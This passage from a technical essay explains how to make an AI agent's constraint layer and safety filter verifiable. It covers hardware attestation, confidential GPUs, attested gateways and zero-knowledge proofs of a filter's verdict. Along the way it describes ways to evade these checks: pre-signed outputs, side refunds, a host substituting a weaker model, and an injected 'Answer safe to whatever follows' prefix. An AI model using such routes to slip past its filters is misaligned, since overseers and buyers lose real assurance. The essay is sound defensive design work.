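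The supplier must not have stored up old signatures. Austgen and colleagues call this pre-signing and give the example of a digital wallet user who obtains a signed transfer, sells their right to the asset, and then submits the transfer to take the asset back. The supplier could similarly have its key sign a batch of 85-dollar quotes in February, before the floor applies, and hand them out in March. A new key that has only been used under version 3 prevents this. Including a random number from the customer's request in each signed quote also helps, because the supplier cannot know in February which numbers customers will choose in March.

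Buyers also need to know how the policy can change. The supplier might want to raise the floor during the month, and β could allow that while blocking any decrease before 1 April. Austgen and colleagues point out that if policies can be arbitrary programs, no general method can decide whether a new policy conflicts with the old one. The function β should therefore compare something simple, such as two numbers.

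A bug fix is harder to handle because it changes the code. When version 4 replaces version 3, it needs the same key, or customers will reject its quotes. Version 3 could check a hardware report from version 4 and then send it the key. But whoever decides which measurements version 3 accepts controls the floor. If the supplier decides, version 3 could send the key to a program with no floor. Customers would be safer if version 3 required a signature from an independent auditor who had read and rebuilt version 4.

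A program that keeps its key only in memory loses it when the machine restarts. To keep a stored copy safe, the storage system must release it only to programs with an accepted measurement. The supplier can always switch the machine off, but this doesn't threaten the floor, because the supplier can't sign quotes without the key. A shutdown would matter more if the supplier had promised to do something, such as pay refunds.

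Running several copies of f is safe for the price floor, because each copy applies the same limit to every quote. But it can break a rule that depends on a running total. If a payments assistant may send each recipient at most 500 dollars a day, two copies that keep separate totals could send one recipient 1,000. To prevent this, either the copies would have to share one record, or the key would have to be limited to one copy.

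### Who would refuse an unsigned quote?

The method is strongest when someone has both the power and a reason to reject unsigned outputs. Who that is depends on the type of output, as these four examples suggest.

| Output | Who rejects it without the credential | Who could make an exception |
|---|---|---|
| A payment from a blockchain wallet | The computers that run the network | No single party |
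| A post on a bot's account | The social media company | The company, or anyone who recovers the password |
| A hotel booking for a family | The family's bank, if it pays only for signed bookings | The bank, but the family has no reason to ask |
| A quote for machine parts | The customer | The customer, who saves 15 dollars a unit on a quote of 85 |

In the travel example, the rule protects the family that pays, so the family wants its bank to refuse any booking that skipped the check. But with the price floor, the customer who would have to refuse the 85-dollar quote benefits from it. A buyer may announce that it accepts only signed quotes, but it will be tempted to make an exception when a cheaper unsigned one arrives.

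A statement that unsigned quotes are not binding has some value, because the rival could not easily force the supplier to honour an 85-dollar offer sent from the laptop. But the supplier can still honour it voluntarily, and both sides would be happy with the result.

To close this gap, the sale has to depend on something that the supplier and the rival don't control, even together. For example, the supplier could keep all its stock in an independent warehouse that releases parts only against signed orders. The supplier could still offer a price of 85, but it could not deliver any parts at that price. An auditor could detect deliveries that bypassed the rule by checking whether the number of parts that left the warehouse matched the quantities on the signed orders.

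The warehouse could then be bribed, like the mediators that Sun and colleagues describe. If the supplier and the rival both gain from a cheap sale, they can afford to pay the warehouse a few dollars a part to ignore it. So the stocktake is necessary, and someone other than the supplier should choose the auditor.

### What one key leaves open

The warehouse can stop deliveries at the wrong price, but the customer may not actually pay the signed price. A salesperson can phone the rival and promise a price of 85 dollars. The rival then accepts a signed quote for 100, the warehouse releases the parts, and the supplier quietly refunds 15 dollars a unit. The supplier could also call the refund a marketing contribution, or give the rival a discount on a different product. In each case, the price rule runs correctly on every quote and the stock matches the orders.

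Sun and colleagues give a comparable example from auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An auctioneer who has seen all the bids can add a fake one just below the highest, so the winner pays more. The pricing program follows its rule exactly, but one of its inputs is false.

A second agent creates a similar gap. Suppose the supplier's owner also owns a trading company with its own agent, its own key and no price floor. The trading company buys parts at 100 dollars with a signed quote and resells them to the rival at 85. The owner loses 15 dollars a unit but may accept that to win a large customer. To prevent this, the supplier would have to name the parts and all the companies under common ownership in its promise, and a buyer would need company records to check it.

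Customers can abuse rules that treat them differently. Suppose the price rule lets one charity buy at 85 dollars and recognises the charity by its key. Austgen and colleagues built their wallet to demonstrate that people can use a TEE to rent out an account secretly without risking theft by the tenant. The charity could put its key in such a wallet and sell the use of its discount to the rival, and the supplier's layer would receive only valid requests made with the charity's key. A possible defence is to ask for a proof of "complete knowledge", which establishes that one party knows the key outright and that no policy restricts how that party uses the key.

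The supplier could still pay refunds if its bank account were also under the control of f, with a policy that blocks payments to customers, because it could open another account. An exclusive credential works for a wallet or an account name because there is only one of each, and whoever holds the credential controls it. But money can reach the rival through any account, and a promise made over the phone doesn't need one.

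## Cover a filter model that runs on a GPU or behind an outside service

The price rule fits easily inside a TEE, but a filter model with billions of parameters usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), often one owned by another company. Suppose the supplier also has its agent answer questions about installing its parts, and promises that Llama Guard 3 checks every answer for dangerous advice. Jin and colleagues used this model in Proof-of-Guardrail, but it ran outside their enclave. The program f sent each text to OpenRouter, a gateway to companies that host AI models, and acted on the verdict it received.

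Anyone who reads the source of f can see which address it calls and which model it requests. The program can also check OpenRouter's certificate, so nobody can redirect the request to an impostor. The hardware report shows that f requested Llama Guard 3 and acted on the response, but not which model produced the response. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust the outside service.

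Trust in an outside host is sometimes misplaced. Wang and Tian cite audits of third-party AI services that found deceptive claims about which model was running, and a study of 428 routers for AI requests, some of which inserted malicious code into the replies. A host has little reason to help the supplier get bad advice past a filter, but it can save money by running a smaller or compressed model under the same name. The supplier could also own the service that f calls, so a buyer should check who controls its address.

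### Authenticate the GPU

The most direct remedy is to run the filter on a GPU that also has hardware protection. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its H100 generation. This mode works only with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The virtual machine loads the model and sends the GPU its commands.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments, patents and NVIDIA's partly open software to reconstruct how the H100 does this. NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into each chip, and only a security processor on the chip can use it. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signatures on its own firmware. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt the traffic between them. The host machine carries that traffic but can't read it.

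A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists the attestation steps as one user understands them:

1. The verifier generates a nonce.
2. The driver asks the GPU for a signed report.
3. The verifier checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that nobody has revoked them.
4. It checks the signature on the report.
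5. It compares the measurements of the driver and firmware with NVIDIA's reference values.

The verifier can check the evidence itself or send it to a service run by NVIDIA, which returns a signed verdict. Either way, the buyer learns that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware. But the measurements in the last step would be the same whether the GPU was running Llama Guard 3 or a program that answers "safe" to everything.

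### Why the GPU's report depends on the CPU's

The GPU runs whatever the virtual machine sends it. A supplier that altered the software in the virtual machine could load a useless filter onto a genuine GPU and still obtain a valid GPU report. It could also run the filter on an ordinary GPU and fetch a report from a confidential one elsewhere. Only the virtual machine's own measurement rules these out, because it shows that the software fetched the report from the same GPU that ran the filter.

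Gu, Valdez and colleagues also conclude that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection. TEE.fail, a physical attack that extracts keys from a server's memory traffic, therefore weakens GPU evidence without attacking the GPU itself. Intel advises customers to attest the CPU and GPU together instead of the GPU alone.

The operator can join the two reports in several ways. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the method used by Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in TEEs. The virtual machine's measurement covers a configuration file and a small start-up program. This program applies the configuration, collects the GPU's evidence and adds the result to the report that the CPU signs. Intel's verification service instead forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and copies NVIDIA's findings into its own verdict.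 An IETF draft proposes a standard format for such a joint verdict, covering Intel virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

The supplier's program could do the joining itself by extending the hash that goes into the CPU's report:

d = Hash(n, x, r, h_F, Hash(GPU report))

Here n, x and r are the nonce, request and reply, as before, and h_F is a hash of the filter. The buyer checks the CPU's report first, because it shows which program filled in the other values.

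### Hash the weights and everything that changes the verdict

The weights of Llama Guard 3, the eight billion numbers it learned in training, take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Including them in the measured image would make it very large, so f can instead contain their expected hash and check the weights when it loads them. It should copy the file into protected memory, hash that copy, stop if the hash doesn't match, and otherwise send the same copy to the GPU. If f hashed the file on disk and then read it again, the supplier could swap the file in between.

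Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme can give two quite different models the same hash. This can happen if the scheme doesn't fix the order of the numbers, perhaps to hide the model's structure, because a second model could contain the same numbers in a different arrangement. It can also happen if the scheme hashes the model too early. If f checks the 16-bit weights and a later setting rounds them to 4 bits, the hash still matches, but the filter may catch less.

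Settings outside the weights matter just as much, as they did for the price rule. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system and, according to Gloria Z, stressed in its report that there were gaps in what the measurement covered, such as environment variables and options the operator passes to a program at startup. For the supplier's filter, h_F should therefore cover the weights, tokenizer, prompt, cut-off score and number format.

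An operator with a private filter also has to keep the filter's weights secret from the cloud host. The operator can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a virtual machine with the right measurement. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* follows this approach and requires the operator to register the hash of the virtual machine's image before releasing production keys.

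### How much confidential mode slows a model down

Confidential mode barely affects the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that large matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The delay comes from traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, because the hardware has to encrypt every command and piece of data.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost of one command on a B200 at about 12 microseconds. A common serving program, vLLM, sends about 185 commands for each step in which it generates a token for every request in the batch:

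185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

With a nine-billion-parameter model and eight requests at once, confidential mode made each step about 50% longer than the normal 4.5 ms. A larger batch makes each step longer but needs about the same number of commands, so the relative slowdown shrinks. Software can also reduce the slowdown by bundling the commands or copying results on a separate thread.

Two other groups tested the older H100 on rented cloud machines. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues used Azure for *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), and Wang, Waqas and Smith used Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The table gives the share of throughput (tokens per second) lost to confidential mode in each test.

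| Model and parameters | GPU | Load | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | H100 | Small to large batches and inputs | 7.5% falling to 4.4% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Mistral, 7 billion | H100 | 10 requests a second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | H100 | 5 requests a second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | B200 | 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
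| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | B200 | 1 to 32 requests at once, modified software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Nemotron 3, 120 billion | B200 | 16 to 64 requests at once | 2.8% falling to 1.7% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | B300 | 128 requests at once, default settings | 21% | Yin and Wang |
| The same model | B300 | 128 requests at once, one setting changed | 9% | Yin and Wang |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by confidential throughput, whereas the table divides by normal throughput, as the other tests do.

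The model's size explains little of this variation. The 72-billion-parameter model lost almost nothing, while an 8-billion-parameter model lost more than a third because its software waited for each encrypted copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies sell confidential computing. Most of the B300 figures also come from single runs. An operator using standard software should therefore plan for a loss of at least 15% until it has tested its own system.

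A filter reads a whole message and writes only a word or two, and none of these tests resembles that. The closest measurement is the time to first token, which confidential mode increased by 22% for Mistral on the H100. On the B200 with 64 requests at once, it increased by 58% for the small Qwen3 model on standard software, from 259 to 409 ms, but by only 2% for Nemotron. Even the 58% increase would add only 150 ms to a reply that takes seconds to write.

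Confidential mode slows a GPU much more when models are moved in and out of its memory. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an H100 swapping between several models had 45% to 70% higher throughput without confidential mode. If the supplier's agent and filter share a GPU, both should stay in its memory. Restarts can also be slow. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a model with 120 billion parameters using the default method, but about 8 seconds when they copied the weights over several connections in parallel.

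Models that need several GPUs have another weakness. Yin and Wang point out that on the B300 a customer cannot attest the host software that directs traffic between the GPUs. Llama Guard 3 fits on one GPU, so this matters more for the agent's own model than for the filter.

### What providers already offer

Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that only Azure and Google Cloud offered confidential H100s for production use. Alibaba Cloud now describes a similar service, in which the virtual machine and the GPU set up an encrypted channel, and applications can request the GPU's report. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which Jin and colleagues used, have no GPU, so the supplier would have to move to an Intel or AMD virtual machine. Its customers would then need new reference values and a different root key.

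In June 2025, Anthropic, working with the security firm Pattern Labs, published *Confidential inference via trusted virtual machines*, which covers ways to keep prompts and model weights secret while a model runs. Gloria Z lists Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil as companies with such systems in production.

These companies set out to prove that they cannot see their users' data. Gloria Z argues that proving a filter checked the output is a fairly small step from there, because a company could put a safety classifier in the measured program and let anyone verify it the same way. The company could still start a second virtual machine without the classifier, so it would also need a way to make that machine's outputs worthless, such as the exclusive signing key described earlier.

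### Record the call with an attested gateway

An operator that keeps using an outside model can at least prove where it sent each request. Wang and Tian do this by running a gateway in a TEE. Their gateway could replace OpenRouter in the supplier's system, with f as its client.

Before sending any text, f sends the gateway a random number. The gateway returns a hardware report that covers this number, the gateway's measurement and two keys, one for encrypting the connection and one for signing records. Once f has checked the report, it sends its request with a contract listing the routes it will accept. Each route specifies a provider, a model, an account and a web address. The contract specifies which route to try first and which failures allow a switch to another. The gateway follows a route only if both the contract and the operator's policy permit it.

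Suppose the contract requires the gateway to try host A first and allows host B only after a temporary failure at A, such as a timeout.

| What the gateway's record contains | Does f accept it? |
|---|---|
| A answers | Yes |
| A times out, then B answers | Yes |
| B answers and nobody tried A | No |
| A fails permanently, then B answers | No |
| A times out, then B answers from an address not in the contract | No |

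When the reply is complete, the gateway signs a record of every attempt, a hash of the reply, the usage the provider reported and the resulting charge. In one test, Wang and Tian deleted the failed first attempt from a record, and the client rejected it.

With one request at a time, Wang and Tian found that the checks added 0.44 ms to the 95th-percentile delay compared with an ordinary gateway. They ran this test on an Apple computer without a TEE, so it leaves out the delay Nitro's isolation adds. They also completed 30 live requests through a Nitro prototype. The first part of each reply typically took about 1.3 seconds to arrive, so a few extra milliseconds would hardly be noticeable.

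The record identifies the host and the model name in the request, but it can't show which model the host ran. Wang and Tian exclude this from their proof. A host that runs a compressed Llama Guard 3 under the usual name would still produce a valid record, and the host also reports the usage figures itself. Tests that identify a model from its outputs can reduce this uncertainty, but they give probabilities, not a signed statement.

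If the supplier uses only one host, it doesn't need a gateway. Its program can call that host directly and include the address, model name and verdict in d. An attested gateway is more useful to a firm that switches between hosts or has many programs calling them. In either case, the supplier can remove most of the remaining need for trust by choosing a host that runs the filter on a confidential GPU and having f check the host's evidence before sending the text. The buyer then only needs to check the report on f and read f's source, because f has already checked the host.

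### Choose where to run a small filter

A small filter may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is close in size to Llama Guard 3, in a protected virtual machine on recent Intel server processors that have circuits for matrix arithmetic, called AMX. Protection added 5.5% to 10.7% overhead compared with running directly on the same hardware, and each new token took less than 200 ms. A three-token verdict would therefore take less than 0.6 seconds once the model had read the message.

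The study also compared costs using Google Cloud's discounted prices for spare machines. When the model handled one request at a time, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the protected CPU. The gap narrowed as batches grew, and the two cost the same at 128 requests per batch. Longer inputs also favour the GPU.

The choice of processor strongly affects how many machines the supplier needs and what they cost. If Llama Guard 3 had to read 300 tokens for each of the supplier's 10,000 daily messages, it would read 3 million tokens a day. At the speed and price that Schnabl and colleagues measured in Amazon's TEE, the supplier would need 19 machines, costing about $174 a day in total.

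A confidential GPU would be busy for only 70 minutes a day if it ran 10,000 checks at 421 ms each, the time a check took through the outside service without a TEE. A supplier renting the GPU by the hour would pay for nearly 23 hours of idle time.

| Where the filter runs | Whom the buyer trusts besides the maker of the CPU's TEE | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CPU inside the TEE | Nobody | Cheapest per token for small batches on a processor with AMX |
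| Confidential GPU | NVIDIA | Up to twice the CPU's cost per token for single requests, equal at 128 |
| Outside service | The model's host and any gateway in between | 4.61 dollars a day for the Nitro server, plus the host's fees |

At 10,000 messages a day, the parts supplier should run the filter on an Intel processor with AMX, inside the same protected virtual machine as the price rule. Its customers would then have one report to check and one chip maker to trust. A firm that already runs its agent's model on a confidential GPU can run the filter on that GPU if it has enough memory. The outside service is the easiest to set up, and it may be good enough if the filter only catches rude replies. A buyer relying on the filter to catch dangerous installation advice should ask for one of the other two setups, or for evidence from the host.

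## Prove the filter's computation with a zero-knowledge proof

A buyer who accepts a hardware report trusts the company that made the chip. If the filter model runs on an outside service, the buyer also has to trust the host. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust either. The supplier or the host sends the proof with the message, and the buyer's computer checks it to confirm that the filter returned "safe" for exactly this text. The check relies on mathematics, so the machine's owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip or stealing a key from memory.

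Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes this idea for whole AI services, where a company commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. For a constraint layer, the supplier only has to prove which verdict the filter returned. If its agent uses GPT-5.1, the supplier could not prove how the agent wrote the reply anyway, because only OpenAI holds those weights.

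### Write down the statement

A proof establishes one exact statement, so the supplier has to fix its terms first.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| W | The filter's weights | The supplier, and everyone else if the filter is open |
| C_W | A cryptographic commitment to W | Everyone |
| F | The exact arithmetic of the filter, including every rounding rule | Everyone |
| p | The instructions that the filter reads before each text | Everyone |
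| o | The text that the buyer received | The buyer and the supplier |

The statement is then:

There are weights W such that Commit(W) = C_W and F(W, p, o) = "safe".

The constraint layer treats "safe" as "allow". A zero-knowledge proof of this statement keeps W secret.

The buyer's software puts its own copy of o into the statement it checks, so the check fails if the supplier proved the verdict for a different, politer text. The buyer doesn't need a nonce, because a deterministic filter always gives the same verdict on the same text. The proof also never expires, whereas Amazon's certificates last three hours.

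The buyer still has to know p. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what a language model computed, requires the client to see the full input and split it into tokens itself. Otherwise the supplier could put "Answer safe to whatever follows" before the text and correctly prove that the model answered "safe".

C_W and F must also come from someone other than the supplier. For an open model such as Llama Guard 3, anyone can download the weights and calculate C_W. Solberg uses a separate hash for the rounding constants and lookup tables, because a server that chose its own tables could change what the model computes.

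### Turn the network into integer arithmetic

Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep only a few significant digits, so the order in which they are added can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

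A proof needs a function with exactly one correct result, but graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on the software and on how many requests they handle together. The varying order is one reason the same prompt can produce different answers even when the model always picks its most likely word, a problem that Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines.

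Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers. Each weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127 with a separate scale. Sable converts the activations, the values that flow through the network, in the same way, one row at a time. For the row (500, −300, 40), the program divides by 4, the smallest power of two that brings every entry into range, to get (125, −75, 10), and stores the 4 as the scale. It multiplies and adds the small integers exactly, then applies the scales once at the end with a fixed rounding rule.

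The proof system does its arithmetic modulo a prime number, which for Sable is 2,130,706,433, so counting starts again from 0 at that number. If the prime were 101, a prover could cheat by replacing a sum of 103 with 2, and every equation would still hold. Solberg prevents this by proving that every quantity stays within set limits. The longest sums in the matrix products stay below 537 million, about a quarter of the prime.

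Those limits assume that every weight is in the range from −127 to 127. Anyone can check this for an open filter. A supplier with a private filter would have to prove it once for each release, and Solberg has not built that proof.

### Commit to the weights and the intermediate values

The supplier needs a commitment to the weights that lets the buyer check a few values at a time. A single hash would not be much use, because the buyer would need all the weights to check it. Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve both build such a commitment in two steps.

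The supplier first encodes the data with a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the N numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at 2N points. For example, the two weights (3, 1) give the polynomial 3 + X, which takes the values 3, 4, 5, 6 at X = 0, 1, 2, 3. If the supplier changes the second weight to 2, the polynomial becomes 3 + 2X and the values become 3, 5, 7, 9, so only the first value stays the same. In general, the encodings of two different lists of N numbers agree in fewer than N of their 2N places. Changing a single weight therefore changes more than half the encoded list, and a few random checks will almost certainly find the difference.

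The supplier then hashes the encoded list in a tree, first hashing small pieces, then pairs of hashes, until only a short fingerprint remains. To reveal one piece, it sends that piece with the neighbouring hashes on the way up, and the buyer recalculates the fingerprint.

The supplier commits to the weights once, but for every message it must also commit to the witness, which is all the intermediate values of the calculation. This takes a lot of memory. In Sable, the witness has about 83 billion numbers for a model with 32.5 billion weights reading 4,096 tokens. The supplier must commit to the witness before it learns the random checks, or it could choose values that pass them.

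### Check a long sum with the sumcheck protocol

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a prover convince a checker that such a sum is correct without the checker adding up the terms. A four-term sum is enough to show how it works.

| Position | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
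| Input | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The supplier claims that the sum of the products is 33 (2 + 2 + 9 + 20).

1. The supplier splits each list in half by the first digit of the position and draws a straight line from each entry in the 0 half to its partner in the 1 half. The weights become (1 + 2t, 2 + 2t) and the inputs (2 + t, 1 + 4t). It multiplies them, adds the products and sends g(t) = 4 + 15t + 10t².
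2. The buyer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 29 = 33. It then picks a random number, say t = 3, and calculates g(3) = 139.
3. Setting t = 3 shrinks the weights to (7, 8) and the inputs to (5, 13). The supplier now has to show that 7 × 5 + 8 × 13 = 139. It draws lines again and sends h(t) = (7 + t)(5 + 8t) = 35 + 61t + 8t².
4. The buyer checks that h(0) + h(1) = 35 + 104 = 139, picks t = 2 and calculates h(2) = 189.
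5. Each list has shrunk to one number, 9 for the weights and 21 for the inputs, and 9 × 21 = 189.

The buyer has reduced a claim about the whole sum to a claim about two numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of the entries in a committed list, and the weights depend only on the buyer's random choices. For example, if the list is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the weights are 2, −4, −3, 6, the number is 2 × 1 − 4 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 6 × 4 = 9.

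Now suppose the supplier claims that the sum is 34. The honest g(t) would fail in step 2, so the supplier sends a different polynomial, such as 4 + 16t + 10t², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 34. At t = 3 this gives 142, but the true sum of the shrunken lists is 139. The supplier must then defend another false claim, and the same thing happens in the next round. At the end, its committed numbers don't give the product it needs.

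The cheat escapes only if the false polynomial equals the true one at the buyer's random number. Two different polynomials with no power higher than t² agree at two points at most. Sable draws these random numbers from a set of about 2¹²⁴ values. A sum of 32,768 terms takes 15 rounds, so the chance of escape is at most about 30 in 2¹²⁴.

The protocol saves no work on four terms, but doubling the number of terms adds only one short round, so a billion terms need 30 rounds. It can also handle a whole matrix product. The buyer picks random weights for the entries in the result, and the supplier proves the weighted total. This leaves a claim about the inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, so the proof works backwards layer by layer from the verdict to the text.

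### Look up the steps that are not sums

Some steps are neither sums nor products, such as rounding, the exponentials a model uses to decide which words to attend to, and the nonlinear functions between its matrix multiplications. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to list every valid pair of input and output in a table and prove that each pair the supplier used is in the table.

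Suppose the rule is "halve and round up", with the table 1→1, 2→1, 3→2, 4→2. The supplier used the pairs (3, 2), (1, 1) and (3, 2). After the supplier has committed to them, the buyer picks a random number, say 10, and turns each pair (a, b) into the single number a + 10b. The table becomes 11, 12, 23, 24, and the supplier's pairs become 23, 11, 23. The supplier says how often it used each table entry, and the buyer checks this equation at a random Z:

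1/(Z − 23) + 1/(Z − 11) + 1/(Z − 23) = 2/(Z − 23) + 1/(Z − 11)

If the supplier had cheated with the pair (3, 1), the left side would contain 1/(Z − 13). The table has no entry 13, so no choice of counts on the right could match that term. The supplier proves the long sum of fractions with a chain of sumchecks, so the buyer does not have to compute it.

Clock arithmetic also lets a prover hide a false pair by repeating it exactly 2,130,706,433 times, because its fractions then add up to zero. Sable makes about 108 billion lookups for 4,096 tokens, so this could happen. It therefore splits them into 103 groups of at most about 1.07 billion each and gives every group its own counts.

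Lookups can also show which number is the largest in a row. Sable subtracts each of the other numbers from the claimed maximum and looks up the result in a table with no negative entries. If any of them were larger than the claimed maximum, the result would be negative and the lookup would fail.

### The final check

The steps so far would require both parties to be online, because the buyer chooses random numbers and the supplier answers them. In practice, the supplier calculates each random number itself by hashing the statement and everything it has already put in the proof, so it cannot know the number before it fixes the values that the number will test. The result is a file that the buyer, an auditor or a court can check at any time.

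The buyer's software then does the following:

1. It compares C_W and the hash of the tables with values from a source that it trusts.
2. It splits its own copy of the text into tokens and adds the published instructions.
3. It recalculates every random number and checks the sums in each round.
4. It checks the leftover claims, such as "the mixed weight is 9", against the commitments. The supplier has to reveal pieces of the encoded lists at random places (153 of them in Sable), and each piece must match the fingerprint and the claim.

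The supplier could keep trying until the hashes came out in its favour. Solberg puts the error of the whole procedure at 1 in 2¹⁰³, which includes the effect of a small puzzle that makes each attempt require about a billion hash calculations.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and each one reveals a little more of the filter's encoded weights. Solberg calculates that someone with about 19,000 proofs could recover every weight. A supplier sending 10,000 proofs a day would reveal its private filter in two days.

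FlashProve hides the weights with random masks. Its commitment is safe for about 16 million proofs, which would last the supplier more than four years. A machine-checked proof in Lean shows that the protocol rejects false statements, accepts true ones and keeps the weights hidden. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), the release includes a slow checker written in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. The checker matters most to a buyer, because a fault in the proving program can't make a correct checker accept a false verdict, though it could reveal the supplier's weights.

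### How the cost has fallen

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed a 2,048-token input. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token on one processor core for Llama-3 8B, a model the size of Llama Guard 3. The preprint does not describe its test set-up. At 150 seconds per token, a proof for a 1,000-token message would take about 42 hours.

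Newer systems are much faster. The speeds in this table come from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg.

| System | Model and parameters | Hardware | Speed | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 2.6 tokens a second | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 174 tokens a minute | – | Yes |
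| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 86 tokens a minute | – | Yes |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens a second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 tokens a second | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | One H100 GPU | 111 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | Yes |

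DeepProve looks slower than the others, but it ran on ordinary processors. It also proves a whole generated reply at once instead of proving the growing text again for each new word. The company Attestable announced its results in August. They come from its own blog, and it describes them as alpha results.

FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only 16.15 billion of its parameters. Solberg allows for this by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters each token uses. This gives 30.2 picoseconds for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve and between 0.48 and 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5. Part of the improvement since 2024 comes from faster GPUs.

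Proving still takes far more compute than running the model. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, 50 times as long as Solberg's own software needs to run the same integer model and about 90 times as long as a well-tuned server needs to run an 8-bit version. For larger jobs, the 50-fold ratio fell to between 41 and 45. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's per-GPU overhead is about 72 times that of ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

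According to Xia and colleagues, the gap is so large because the parts of a GPU that make AI fast are built for matrix products of low-precision numbers, while proof systems mostly use its ordinary integer circuits. The witness is also much larger than the model, and the prover has to encode and hash all of it. It often doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, so the prover has to move it back and forth or recalculate it. Sable needed 101 GiB of ordinary memory for its smallest job and FlashProve needs about 260 GB, so the supplier would have to rent a machine with that much memory as well as a GPU.

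At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, Sable's proof for a 4,096-token text cost 6.4 cents. Combining four such texts in one proof lowered the cost to 4.4 cents each, because they share the work on the weights. A proof for a single 16,384-token text cost 28 cents.

### Prove one word from an eight-billion-parameter filter

The filter suits these systems well because its answer is one word. By default, FlashProve proves a single token, the most likely one after a given text. The supplier would input the filter's instructions followed by the message, and prove that the next token is "safe". If the model usually writes a line break before its verdict, the supplier can add the line break to the input.

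A stricter layer might require proving a different statement. Suppose it blocks any text the model gives more than a 20% chance of being unsafe. A proof that "safe" was the most likely word would not show that the text met this limit, so the proof would have to compare the scores of "safe" and "unsafe".

No published test covers Llama Guard 3, so the following figures are estimates for a filter with eight billion parameters and a 1,000-token message. FlashProve's speed gives:

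8 × 10⁹ parameters × 1,000 tokens × 0.56 picoseconds ≈ 4.5 seconds

FlashProve reached that speed by proving 24 texts together, so a single message will take longer. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove one text and 253.1 seconds to prove four, which suggests about 39 seconds of shared work plus 53.5 seconds per text. If the shared time scales with model size, and the time per text scales with both model size and text length, a single message would take 9.6 + 3.2 ≈ 13 seconds.

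| Estimate | 24 messages together | One message alone |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time per message | 4.5 s | 13 s |
| GPU cost per message at 2.50 dollars an hour | 0.3 cents | 0.9 cents |
| GPU time for 10,000 messages a day | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| GPU cost per day | 31 dollars | 89 dollars |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because they leave out the filter's instructions and the second column is based on a system without zero knowledge. They are still accurate enough to show that price is no longer the main obstacle. The Nitro server costs the supplier 4.61 dollars a day. In the cheaper case, one extra sale a day, at a profit of 30 dollars a part, would cover the difference between that and the cost of the proofs.

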